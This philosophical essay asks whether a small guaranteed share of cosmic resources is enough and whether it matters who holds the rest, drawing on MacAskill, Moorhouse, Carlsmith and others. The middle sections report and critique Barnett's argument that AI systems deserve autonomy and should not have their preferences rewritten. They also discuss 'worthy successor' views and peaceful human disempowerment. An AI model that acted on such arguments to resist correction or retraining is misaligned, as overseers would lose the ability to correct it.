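Nobody knows what it would be like to own a billion stars, so it may help to picture a more ordinary good life. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or elsewhere, join whatever groups and cultures they like, and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, and people bargain instead of going to war. Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. At ten billion people per star, they would need ten of the 10<sup>22</sup> star systems.

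A person living in that world would struggle to name anything they lacked. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still be missing most of the value of the best feasible future, in ways its inhabitants might not notice. The population might be tiny compared with what the stars could support. People might own digital beings and leave those beings much worse off than they could have been. A few early settlers might have claimed all the resources of space.

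Other flaws would affect the inhabitants' own lives. Their society might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Or people might be mistaken about what well-being is and get everything they wanted without getting what was good for them. A defender of the small share can reply that owning more galaxies would not help with either problem.

How much the utopia lacks also depends on how we measure value. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure it with gambles. They call a near-best future "eutopia", and count it as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than that other future for certain. In a shorter version of the essay, *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, the extinction comes in a few hundred years.

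By this measure, anyone who thinks the common-sense utopia has only a thousandth of the value of eutopia must think it no better than a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of eutopia and extinction otherwise. Someone who would refuse that gamble, and others with much better odds, has some evidence that the utopia already contains most of what they care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, since it implies that many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction. They accept this because they find that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy, a conclusion that depends on whether value keeps rising with resources.

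Moorhouse has also warned against thinking of a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he wrote that the joy, freedom and discovery in such a world would be "entirely real" and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved and enjoyed so far.

### Enough for what?

In the same thread, Moorhouse described the view that the future is great as long as "your neck of the woods" is how you want it and the rest contains nothing you find morally repugnant. People who hold this view accept that other values will guide almost all of the future. Moorhouse thinks the view may be less tenable than it first appears, though "not totally doomed".

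Whether a small guaranteed share is enough depends on what people want from it. It could be enough for a person's own life, for their community and its way of life, or for their hopes for the universe. These are separate claims, and the first is much easier to defend than the third.

Most of what people want for their own lives, such as a long life, good health, a beautiful home, friends and time to learn things, would use a negligible part of a billion star systems. The main exceptions are wants that depend on comparison with others, which no guarantee could satisfy for everyone. Shulman and Bostrom observe that pleasure from high status or power over others is "structurally scarce", since not everybody can be above average.

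Communities would have plenty of resources too. At the same rate, a community of a million people would have 10<sup>15</sup> star systems, and could build its own towns, run its own schools and keep its own laws. Its way of life would be less certain to survive, because its members would have to keep wanting it. 80,000 Hours suggests that media companies could use AI to make increasingly addictive content that reshapes people's preferences. A community could keep all its stars and still see its children adopt a culture made elsewhere. Some ways of life also make demands on outsiders. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, according to most religions, it is a catastrophe that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Believers who feel bound to convert everyone will not be satisfied with a territory where they can worship in peace.

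Some people may only want something to exist somewhere in the universe, such as a galaxy that stays wild for ever. A small share would be enough for that, since 0.1% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts is 20 million. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect that a tiny fraction of resources could fulfil many ethical ideals and aesthetic or sentimental projects.

But if the wilderness group wants as much wilderness as possible, its 20 million galaxies are a thousandth of what it hoped for, unless others also leave theirs wild. Its members could live in the common-sense utopia, with perfect lives and a thriving community, and still get almost none of the wilderness they wanted.

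Defenders of the small share can answer that few people hope for things like more wild galaxies. That may change if, as MacAskill and Assadi suggest, people's spending shifts towards moral causes as they get richer. Wealth would then make a small share seem less adequate for everything else people care about, even though it makes that share ample for their own lives.

### The two conditions

The case assumes that the share is secure, even where only one's own life is concerned. A party that has given up 99% of its influence has little left to defend the rest with. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to design a good division than to make sure that neither side later tramples the other. Humans would have to protect their 0.01% from digital minds that outnumbered and outpaced them. One possibility is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and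 that design their successors to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom liken this to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent.

The case also depends on nobody using the rest of the resources for things one thinks terrible. This condition is very strict for anyone who cares about the universe as a whole. Suppose that a party has 0.1% of all resources and its use of them scores 1 per unit by its own measure, which adds 0.001 to the total. If everyone else's use scores −0.01 per unit, which is only mildly bad, the other 99.9% adds about −0.01, ten times as much in the opposite direction. Even at about −0.001 per unit, everyone else's use would cancel out all the good the party did.

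Moorhouse and MacAskill include minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings in their common-sense utopia. Shulman and Bostrom would also require any compromise to limit the very efficient production of misery that digital minds would make possible, even if this left humans somewhat worse off. Most people could probably agree to limit suffering in these ways, whatever else they wanted.

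They would find it harder to agree on what else is terrible. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, some environmentalist and suffering-focused views might treat widespread settlement of other star systems as a moral catastrophe, however people divided those systems up. Someone with such a view cannot be content with a small share unless nearly everyone else leaves other star systems unsettled. And if the temple builders think it terrible to leave any world without a temple, they will object to the wilderness group having even its 0.1%.

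## The case that it does not matter who holds the larger share

Someone who is content with a small guaranteed share may still care a great deal about what happens to the rest. But some people think it doesn't matter who gets the rest, at least if they get it peacefully. Some of these people think that those who take over, such as AI systems, may deserve it as much as we do. Others expect everyone who reflects for long enough to end up with the same values, so that the stars will be used to promote those values whoever owns them. A person can hold either belief without the other. They might think AI systems are entitled to a share even if those systems never come to agree with us, or they might think a dictator doesn't deserve his power but still expect him to come round to the right values.

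### What the aristocrats lost

In January 2025, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the EA Forum, commented there on the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost much of its influence because of the Industrial Revolution, yet people generally don't consider that a bad thing. Barnett's first reason was that individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off, because the world is not zero-sum. His second was that the many people who were not aristocrats mostly gained from industry, and their freedom to run their own lives mattered too.

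Barnett had made the argument at greater length earlier that month in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), which distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful case, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but people and AI systems coexist and both benefit. Disempowerment would be violent if, for example, AI systems stole everyone's wealth or heated the atmosphere until humans could not survive. Many aristocrats invested in the new industries and profited, and Barnett thinks people could likewise invest in an AI economy, or even upload their minds to computers and join it, though all of this assumes that property rights hold.

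The fate of individual aristocrats is relevant only to the worry about welfare. It doesn't answer someone who accepts that everyone might be comfortable but still minds losing influence. Barnett's better argument against that person appeals to the interests of others. He thinks advanced AI systems may be moral patients, meaning their interests count morally for their own sake. If they are, he sees no reason to deny them freedom just because they aren't biological. We let children grow up, take on the freedoms of adults and become powerful, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to a sufficiently sophisticated AI.

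Barnett also asks readers to imagine parents who have their children genetically engineered to serve them. If a child developed a wish of its own, even a harmless one such as collecting paperclips, the parents would rewrite its preferences by force. Most of us would find this horrifying. Barnett thinks the usual approach to AI alignment is strikingly similar, and that the most obvious difference is what the minds are made of. In his *Quick takes*, a series of short posts, he calls the attempt to privilege human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective.

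Barnett would extend freedoms to AI systems gradually, because we know much less about how they will turn out than about how children will. He would restrict systems that proved dangerous, much as we imprison violent people. He objects to the idea that we may delete or rewrite a mind simply because it doesn't share our preferences.

### How far the comparison goes

Commoners were undoubtedly conscious, but Guillaume Corlouer, replying to Barnett's post, noted that AI systems might have sophisticated cognitive abilities without experiencing anything. Barnett thinks consciousness is widespread among animals, so it probably does something useful and might easily arise in machines that behave similarly. He also leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether beings get what they want, so an AI with rich preferences might matter morally even if it felt no pleasure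 or pain. Anyone who thinks only experience matters would be taking a huge risk by handing most of the stars to minds that may not experience anything.

Commoners also had wishes of their own, whereas developers shape what AI systems want. Another reader joked that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot of the time, had legal rights, its developer Anthropic could get it to sign them all away by asking nicely. If AI systems like that held 90% of all resources on paper, whoever had trained them would hold much of the influence.

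Lukas Finnveden asked how AI systems would get rich. The aristocracy's relative wealth fell because other people earned wages. But humans start out with all the wealth, and AI systems are so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett answered that freed slaves gained some independence through paid work, even though most of them started with almost nothing. He added that capital is abundant today relative to labour, so AI workers might earn more than their running costs until they saturated the market, and that regulation might keep them scarce. If Finnveden is right, though, AI systems will get a large share mainly if people give it to them or lose control of it, rather than by earning it as workers did in the Industrial Revolution.

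### Impartial about owners, but not about uses

Suppose that AI systems are conscious and have goals of their own. An impartial observer would give no extra weight to human values just because humans hold them, but would still care about what each party did with its resources. The observer should want AI systems to have more if they would get twice as much value from each unit of resources as people would, and less if they would get half as much. We can't work out which is true from the principle that we should not discriminate against AI systems for being made of silicon.

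A being's right to freedom also doesn't entitle it to most of the universe. We owe children a decent upbringing and, later, a vote, but not a vast share of all resources. AI systems could have legal protection, property and control over their own lives whether they held 1% of all resources or 99%. Barnett's comparison with children is a good reason not to confiscate what an AI has fairly earned, but it offers little guidance on how to divide stars that nobody has earned.

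Barnett expects AI systems to develop goals at least as diverse and complex as ours, though he is aware that many people fear they would use resources for worthless things, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. His main support for this prediction is that acting intelligently in the real world takes a sophisticated mind, but a sophisticated mind can still want something dull or terrible.

Even a preference utilitarian should prefer that a galaxy go to somebody other than an AI that would fill it with paperclips. The AI would get what it wants, but the same galaxy could support a vast number of other beings who would also get what they wanted.

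### If our descendants' values will change anyway

Human values would change even if nobody built advanced AI. Hanson, the economist who expects machine minds to speed up growth, accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values. He doesn't think the future would be terrible if they got so used to communicating by text that they stopped talking aloud, and if most of them lost interest in music. Animals with brains have been competing for at least half a billion years, and he thinks their lives have been worth living on average. He would rather accept modest changes in values than take the enormous risk of creating a single all-powerful AI to prevent them.

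The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's view in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of essays on how agents with different values should treat one another. In this reconstruction, Hanson thinks people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems to be more violent and to want things that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations. He thinks AI systems will be roughly human-like because they will have to fit into human jobs, and that laws will constrain them as laws constrain people. He also thinks future humans will differ from us more than we expect.

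Carlsmith doubts that working in a human economy would give AI systems human-like values, or that the law would protect us from them once they held most of the hard power. He is more interested in the prediction that our descendants' values will drift until the world they create is worthless from our point of view. If it is correct, and we care about the future having value, we have reason to worry about our descendants as well, rather than to stop worrying about AI.

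Someone might reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because practically everyone is glad to have their own values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have convinced him that he was wrong. If so, preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence, since he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

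The same test applies to Barnett's example of the aristocrats. Our approval of their decline proves little, since we live in the society that replaced theirs. An eighteenth-century duke who fully understood modern life might also approve, because people still raise families, cure the sick and build beautiful things, and he presumably cared about all of these. Nobody knows whether we would recognise as much of what we care about in a civilisation run by AI systems.

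Hanson can fairly say that he claims to accept only modest change. But he has also predicted that continued competition will lead our descendants to value reproduction directly and abstractly, after which their values will never need to change again. That is hard to see as a modest change, and it would be a kind of lock-in that nobody had chosen.

### A worthy successor

Dan Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, has proposed that the aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. The cosmologist Martin Rees, a guest on the podcast, sees humanity as a stepping stone. The title of his episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the test of worthiness.

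Faggella cares very much who holds the larger share, but doesn't assume that it should be humans. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts this outlook with a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if they had reflected a great deal and did nothing we found morally offensive. Both sides want to avoid the obvious catastrophes, but Moorhouse thinks they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

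Consciousness seems too low a bar. A conscious successor could be cruel, or care only about its own status. If we set a higher bar, we have to decide what counts as worthy using our own values or those we would hold on reflection. *Alignment and succession*, a critical post on LessWrong about the ideology of replacing humanity with AI, warns against trying to maximise some quantity, such as entropy or complexity. A reader agreed that we should be very suspicious if a mathematical argument implied that the ideal universe was a uniform cloud of gas, but he thought people might one day welcome AI successors simply because they found them compassionate and intelligent. But companies will want to make their AI systems likeable whether or not the systems are wise.

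In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, Carlsmith suggested that the successor could be a wiser civilisation, in which AI helps people think more clearly and do better philosophy, rather than a single entity. On this view, humanity never has to judge a candidate and hand over the universe.

### Between control and surrender

Carlsmith's essays are also the fullest attempt to find a position between clinging to control and giving it up. He starts from a mistrust that he calls "deep atheism" and associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk. A deep atheist doesn't expect nature to produce good outcomes by itself, or intelligence either, since a brilliant mind might want anything. If we trust neither, we may be tempted to try to control everything ourselves.

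Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile, so a powerful agent whose values are even slightly wrong may destroy nearly everything of value if it pursues them hard enough. Carlsmith observes that by this reasoning we can hardly trust other people either, since their values also differ from ours. Everyone would then have a reason to want the whole universe. But we already know a good deal about living with people whose values differ from our own, and Carlsmith thinks ethical and political traditions such as liberalism, tolerance and respect for boundaries should guide how we share power among different sets of values, as well as what we do with spare resources.

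An older worry is that any attempt to shape future values is tyranny. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that had learned to remake human nature and could therefore choose the values of everyone who came after it. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, and said that teachers who pass it on are like old birds teaching young birds to fly. Without such a law, he thought, teachers would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

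Carlsmith thinks Lewis failed to distinguish between creating a being with particular values and changing the values of one that already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. You haven't brainwashed Alice, because she never existed, and Bob is as free as anyone else even though you knew what he would choose. If Alice did exist, breaking into her house and rewiring her brain would be very different. Carlsmith admits that current methods of training AI look uncomfortably like rewiring, because developers keep altering a system that already exists and may have come to want something else. He also thinks tyranny is possible without brainwashing, since a dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

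Giving up all influence over the future's values isn't neutral either, because those values would then depend on whoever else is trying to influence them and on blind processes such as natural selection, which produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. Carlsmith sees no reason why these influences should always be more legitimate than ours.

He therefore wants people to keep some influence but to use it with great care. He would put off irrevocable choices until civilisation is much wiser, and make them through fair, inclusive and legitimate processes. He would also distinguish between people who have different values and people who violate boundaries. We may stop a murderer by force, perhaps even by altering his mind if there is no other way, but we should treat a law-abiding neighbour who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard very differently.

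This advice is more useful for deciding how to behave than for deciding who should get what. Leaving the neighbour her backyard is easy, but she might also ask for a tenth of the galaxies, and when nobody owns anything yet, we can't work out where the boundaries should go from respect for boundaries alone. The advice does count against both seizing everything because other people's values are imperfect and giving everything away because ours might be. Carlsmith himself says that this kind of tolerance isn't enough to ensure a good future.

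### If everyone came to agree

The size of each party's share would not matter if everyone came to hold the same good values. Every owner would then use resources equally well, so redistributing them would gain nothing. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes trusting in this kind of convergence as one coherent way to be at ease about future values.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational), in which most people with power arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to act on it. If this were likely under reasonably good conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a wonderful future, because he would work out what was best and then want to do it. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts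 believed this.

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people might still reach one if they tried to. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to make them. To reach a near-best future, though, people would have to want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor because she thinks it is the best thing she can do. If she would switch to another cause on learning that it was better, she has the right kind of motivation. If she would carry on regardless, her efforts may do a lot of good, but she won't come to share the aims of people who started out with other causes.

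### Agreement so far

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are really about facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this agreement is largely about means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support hospitals, because good health helps people both feel pleasure and achieve their goals. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second might regard as a disaster.

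People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890, its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If societies agree partly for practical reasons like these, they may stop agreeing once those reasons weaken.

People have done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move apart as they do more. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Future people may also change their own minds and bodies drastically and take advice from AI systems with different personalities, so they could end up much further apart than people are today.

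Past moral progress looks like better evidence. Slavery is illegal, women have far more rights than they used to, and many dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. But we judge this progress by modern values, and it is trivially true that values have moved towards them. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. The trend may also have causes that won't last. Perhaps liberal societies have done better in industrial economies, an advantage that could vanish when human labour is no longer worth anything.

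Moorhouse and MacAskill add that values may have worsened in some ways. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and humans now kill about 200 million chickens a day. A total utilitarian might also regret that families have become much smaller. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would have more than a billion people today.

Even if moral progress has been real, it might not continue. Much of it came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that. Engineers might design digital minds that enjoy serving others and never complain, even if there is something wrong with making them serve.

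### Better advice and more money

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and show them errors in their reasoning. That might bring many people's views closer together, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect everyone to end up with the same views. People would begin with different intuitions and choose different ways to reflect. Many would limit the advice they asked for, as politicians do when they choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. A committed environmentalist might want to hear how best to protect nature, but not that nature doesn't matter.

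Others would ignore the conclusion even if they knew they would reach it after long reflection. If you suspected that thousands of years of reflection would convince you it was wrong to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still give your partner a birthday present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of such reflection as confusing, expect it to leave their views much as they are, or find their wiser selves undesirably alien.

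Extra wealth might make people more altruistic, since most of them want to spend only so much on themselves. So far, extra wealth has not had much of this effect. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as a wish for a thousand more years of bliss or for more galaxies than a rival has.

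Altruists might also come to control most of the wealth by saving more than everyone else. But a selfish person who wants to live forever could be just as patient, and so could someone devoted to a terrible cause.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that convergence is doubtful whichever theory of ethics is right. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers have something to converge on, much as scientists do. But most people might find the moral truth bizarre, and they might not want to act on it.

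Some philosophers, called internalists, think you can't sincerely believe something is wrong without being at least somewhat reluctant to do it. If they are right, people may avoid finding out what morality demands, as many of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think someone can hold such a belief and feel no reluctance at all. On this view, everyone might learn the moral truth and carry on as before, like people who think they should give more to charity and still don't.

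Anti-realists deny that there are any such facts. Subjectivism is one anti-realist view. In its simplest form, a future is better if you prefer it, so "accurate" convergence would mean that everyone comes to share your present preferences. Everyone else could say the same about their own preferences, and they can't all be right. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what people would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. But if no process is objectively correct, each person has to choose how much to trust their first intuitions, whether to care about consistency, and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

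Even people who reached the same theory might not agree closely enough. Two people who both become classical utilitarians would want as much happiness as possible, but they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill call choices like these "free parameters" and see no reason why two people should make them all the same way if there is no fact of the matter.

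This argument is more persuasive under anti-realism than under realism. Nobody knows how people would react to a moral truth once they understood it, and the examples about charity come from people who have reflected very little. Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism but is less sure of it than many of the people he writes about, thinks we should make sure we could notice a moral truth, if there is one, and respond to it. The point about free parameters also depends on small differences mattering a great deal. If a wide range of futures were nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough.

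Even if people would converge in good conditions, those conditions might never arise. Humanity could go extinct first. Competition could produce a future that nobody chose, or false ideas could spread because they are catchy and then become impossible to dislodge. Whoever is in charge when the important decisions become permanent may not have reflected much.

A dictator is a much worse bet than he first appears. Suppose that one person in ten would come to the right values and act on them. If we made a random person ruler of the universe, there would be a 10% chance that the right values guided all resources and a 90% chance that they guided none. If everyone got an equal share, the right values would certainly guide about a tenth of all resources. The expected share is the same, but a dictator has usually fought for his position, and there is little reason to think that such people are unusually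 open to moral argument. With many owners, those who don't come to the right values may also be able to trade.

### MacAskill's changing estimate

When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them in more depth.

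These figures are judgements, since nobody has a sample of civilisations to count. MacAskill's estimate rose about tenfold because of arguments rather than new data. That estimate also covers several ways the future could go well, including trade between people who never agree, so it isn't his probability of convergence.

An expected value of 10% could mean that there is a one-in-ten chance everyone converges on the right values, and that the future is almost worthless if they don't. It could also mean that a tenth of all resources is sure to go to people with the right values, while the rest produces nothing of value. Both have the same expected value, but who holds the larger share matters far more in the second case.

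## Whether extra resources keep adding value

If good values guide a tenth of all resources and the rest produces nothing, the future reaches a tenth of its potential only if value rises in proportion to resources. If a modest amount of resources can do most of the good that any amount could, guiding a tenth or even a thousandth of them is nearly as good as guiding them all. Much of the disagreement about falling shares is therefore about how the value a party can create, by its own measure, changes with the amount of resources it has.

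Suppose a party permanently holds 0.1% of 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, which is 10<sup>19</sup>, and doesn't care what happens to the rest. Here are three curves it might have, with x as the number of star systems it holds:

- On a linear curve, value is proportional to x, and the party gets 0.1% of the possible value.
- On a logarithmic curve, value is proportional to log x, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Starting from a unit of one star system, the party gets 19/22 of the possible value, or about 86%.
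- On a bounded curve, value is x/(x + 10<sup>11</sup>), which climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. It is half full at 10<sup>11</sup> star systems, about one galaxy, and the party gets all but a hundred-millionth of the possible value.

| Star systems held | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> (everything) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (10%) | 10% | 95% | all but a ten-billionth |
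| 10<sup>20</sup> (1%) | 1% | 91% | all but a billionth |
| 10<sup>19</sup> (0.1%) | 0.1% | 86% | all but a hundred-millionth |
| 10<sup>11</sup> (one galaxy) | a hundred-billionth | 50% | 50% |

A party whose share falls from 10% to 1% loses nine-tenths of its value on the linear curve, about a twentieth on the logarithmic curve, and less than a billionth on the bounded one.

These curves are only illustrations, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. If the logarithmic curve started from one galaxy instead of one star system, the 0.1% share would be worth 8/11 of the total, or 73%. If the bounded curve were half full at 10<sup>19</sup> star systems, the same share would be worth only about half. We therefore need to know where extra resources start to add less and less, as well as whether they do.

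The case for the linear curve is that a happy life seems no less valuable because other happy people live a billion light years away. If each region adds to the total value independently, two identical regions are worth twice as much as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value if nobody did much good with the other galaxies.

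Even for a utilitarian, extra resources might add less and less value for practical reasons. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that utilitarians might use their resources to look for a way to create infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to their chance of success.

### The case for a ceiling

In the simplest theory with a ceiling, value always rises with the sum of everyone's well-being but never passes some limit. MacAskill and Assadi call this bounded total utilitarianism.

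It appeals mainly because it fits the intuition that the common-sense utopia is already a good part of the way to the best possible future. On the linear curve, the utopia's ten star systems have only 10<sup>−21</sup> of the possible value, so a gamble with a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of the best possible future, and extinction otherwise, would be ten times as good. Few people would call that gamble an improvement.

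Taking this intuition at face value requires a very low ceiling on value. The bounded curve in the table gives the common-sense utopia only a ten-billionth of the possible value, and the logarithmic curve gives it 1/22, or about 5%. A bounded curve of this form would give the utopia more than half the possible value only if it reached half its maximum at fewer than ten star systems. So someone can believe firmly in diminishing returns and still have to accept that the common-sense utopia misses almost all the possible value. But if the ceiling were so low that the world was already close to it, MacAskill and Assadi point out, a long future could add little, and the longtermist case for protecting that future would be much weaker.

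A ceiling on value also helps with some old puzzles about gambling, such as the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. You have a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and a 1/8 chance of 8, so each possible ending adds 1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible endings, so if value has no ceiling, the expected value is infinite and someone who maximises it should give up any finite amount to play. With a ceiling, the prizes eventually stop growing, so the expected value is finite and there is a limit to how much they should give up.

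A finite universe has the same effect. If the prizes are star systems and nobody can win more than 10<sup>22</sup>, the supply runs out after about 73 doublings, and the game is worth only about 74 star systems even to someone with linear values. But the puzzle remains for anyone who thinks the supply might be unlimited, as it could be if the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is a willingness to swap something certain and very good for a minuscule chance of something vastly better. A ceiling on value rules this out but has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, requiring us to give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. It may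 be timid, sometimes permitting us to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

People with bounded values are timid about risk. On the bounded curve, a party with a thousand galaxies has about 99.9% of the value it could ever have, so it should refuse a gamble with a 0.1% chance of losing everything, even if it would otherwise win the entire universe. Refusing seems less absurd than betting a utopia at odds of one in 10<sup>20</sup>, but it isn't obviously right.

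Moorhouse and MacAskill mention another solution, which is to keep value linear and add a rule against fanatical gambles. A person could then refuse to bet the common-sense utopia while admitting that the bet was the more valuable option. Moorhouse and MacAskill still find it intuitively wrong to value a tiny chance of a grand future so highly.

### Distant civilisations

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, what we should do depends on the lives of people we will never meet. Suppose distant civilisations have already filled a thousand galaxies with flourishing lives. On the bounded curve, the universe is then about 99.9% of the way to its limit, and we can add at most the last 0.1%. If we are alone, filling our first galaxy would take the universe halfway to the limit. MacAskill and Assadi think it absurd that what it is best for us to do today should depend on the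 fortunes of aliens or ancient societies.

This dependence also weakens the case for being content with a small share, because a curve that flattens out is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Let B be the number of star systems elsewhere that other civilisations use as well as we would. Let T be everything within our reach, s the party's share and k the halfway point of the curve. The value that the share adds, as a fraction of what all our resources would add, is:

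(s/T) × (B + T + k)/(B + s + k)

With s = 10<sup>19</sup>, T = 10<sup>22</sup> and k = 10<sup>11</sup>, the answer depends almost entirely on B. If B is zero, the 0.1% share does practically as much good as all our resources would. If B is 10<sup>19</sup>, it does about half as much. If other civilisations control as much as we could ever reach, so that B is 10<sup>22</sup>, it does 0.2% as much. If B is far larger than that, the figure settles at 0.1%, the same as on the linear curve, although everything we do would then matter very little in absolute terms.

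B may well be that large. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, according to the leading theories in cosmology, the observable universe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. They infer that vast numbers of alien civilisations very probably exist. But nobody has found one, and we would also need to know whether the lives in them are good.

The same thing happens on many theories that don't simply add up value. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that a large enough "background population", the people our choices can't affect, makes these theories agree in practice with additive ones.

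Average utilitarians want average well-being to be as high as possible. Suppose they can create either ten people with a well-being of 9 or a hundred people with a well-being of 7. If nobody else exists, they prefer the ten. But if a million other people exist, with an average well-being of 5, they prefer the hundred. The ten would add 10 × (9 − 5) = 40 points above that average and the hundred would add 100 × (7 − 5) = 200, so the hundred would raise the overall average more. When so many other people exist, average utilitarians in effect add up how far each new life exceeds a fixed level, here 5. Philosophers call this critical-level utilitarianism.

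An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), gives a formula for how large the background population must be, and in this example 13 people are enough. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for their results to matter in practice, so arguments from the size of the future may work even for people who deny that value adds up. An average utilitarian would still want more lives only if those lives were better than the background average.

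Someone who wants to keep a ceiling could apply it only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, we care about what happens in our bubble, however many others there are. They object that the view can lead us to reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some. That is a real drawback, but many people probably do care more about what their own civilisation makes of itself than about a cosmic total, and the argument from distant aliens gives them no reason to give up the ceiling.

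### No matching limit on badness

There may be no limit to how bad things can get, even if there is a limit to how good they can get. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this is certain to happen unless someone builds a powerful new technology. The technology might end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts, but it might also make the hell ten times as large. How likely would the larger hell have to be before we shouldn't build the technology?

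If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, we should build it only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. If badness levelled off, so that the larger hell was only twice as bad, we should accept a chance of up to 50%. MacAskill and Assadi find the 10% limit at least fairly plausible. A hell ten times the size does seem many times worse, even though a utopia enlarged by the same amount doesn't seem close to ten times as good.

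On one view, there is a low limit on how good the future can be but no limit on how bad it can be. If the common-sense utopia is close to that limit, filling all 10<sup>22</sup> star systems with suffering would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of such a future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that someone with this view might have to favour human extinction, which they count against the view.

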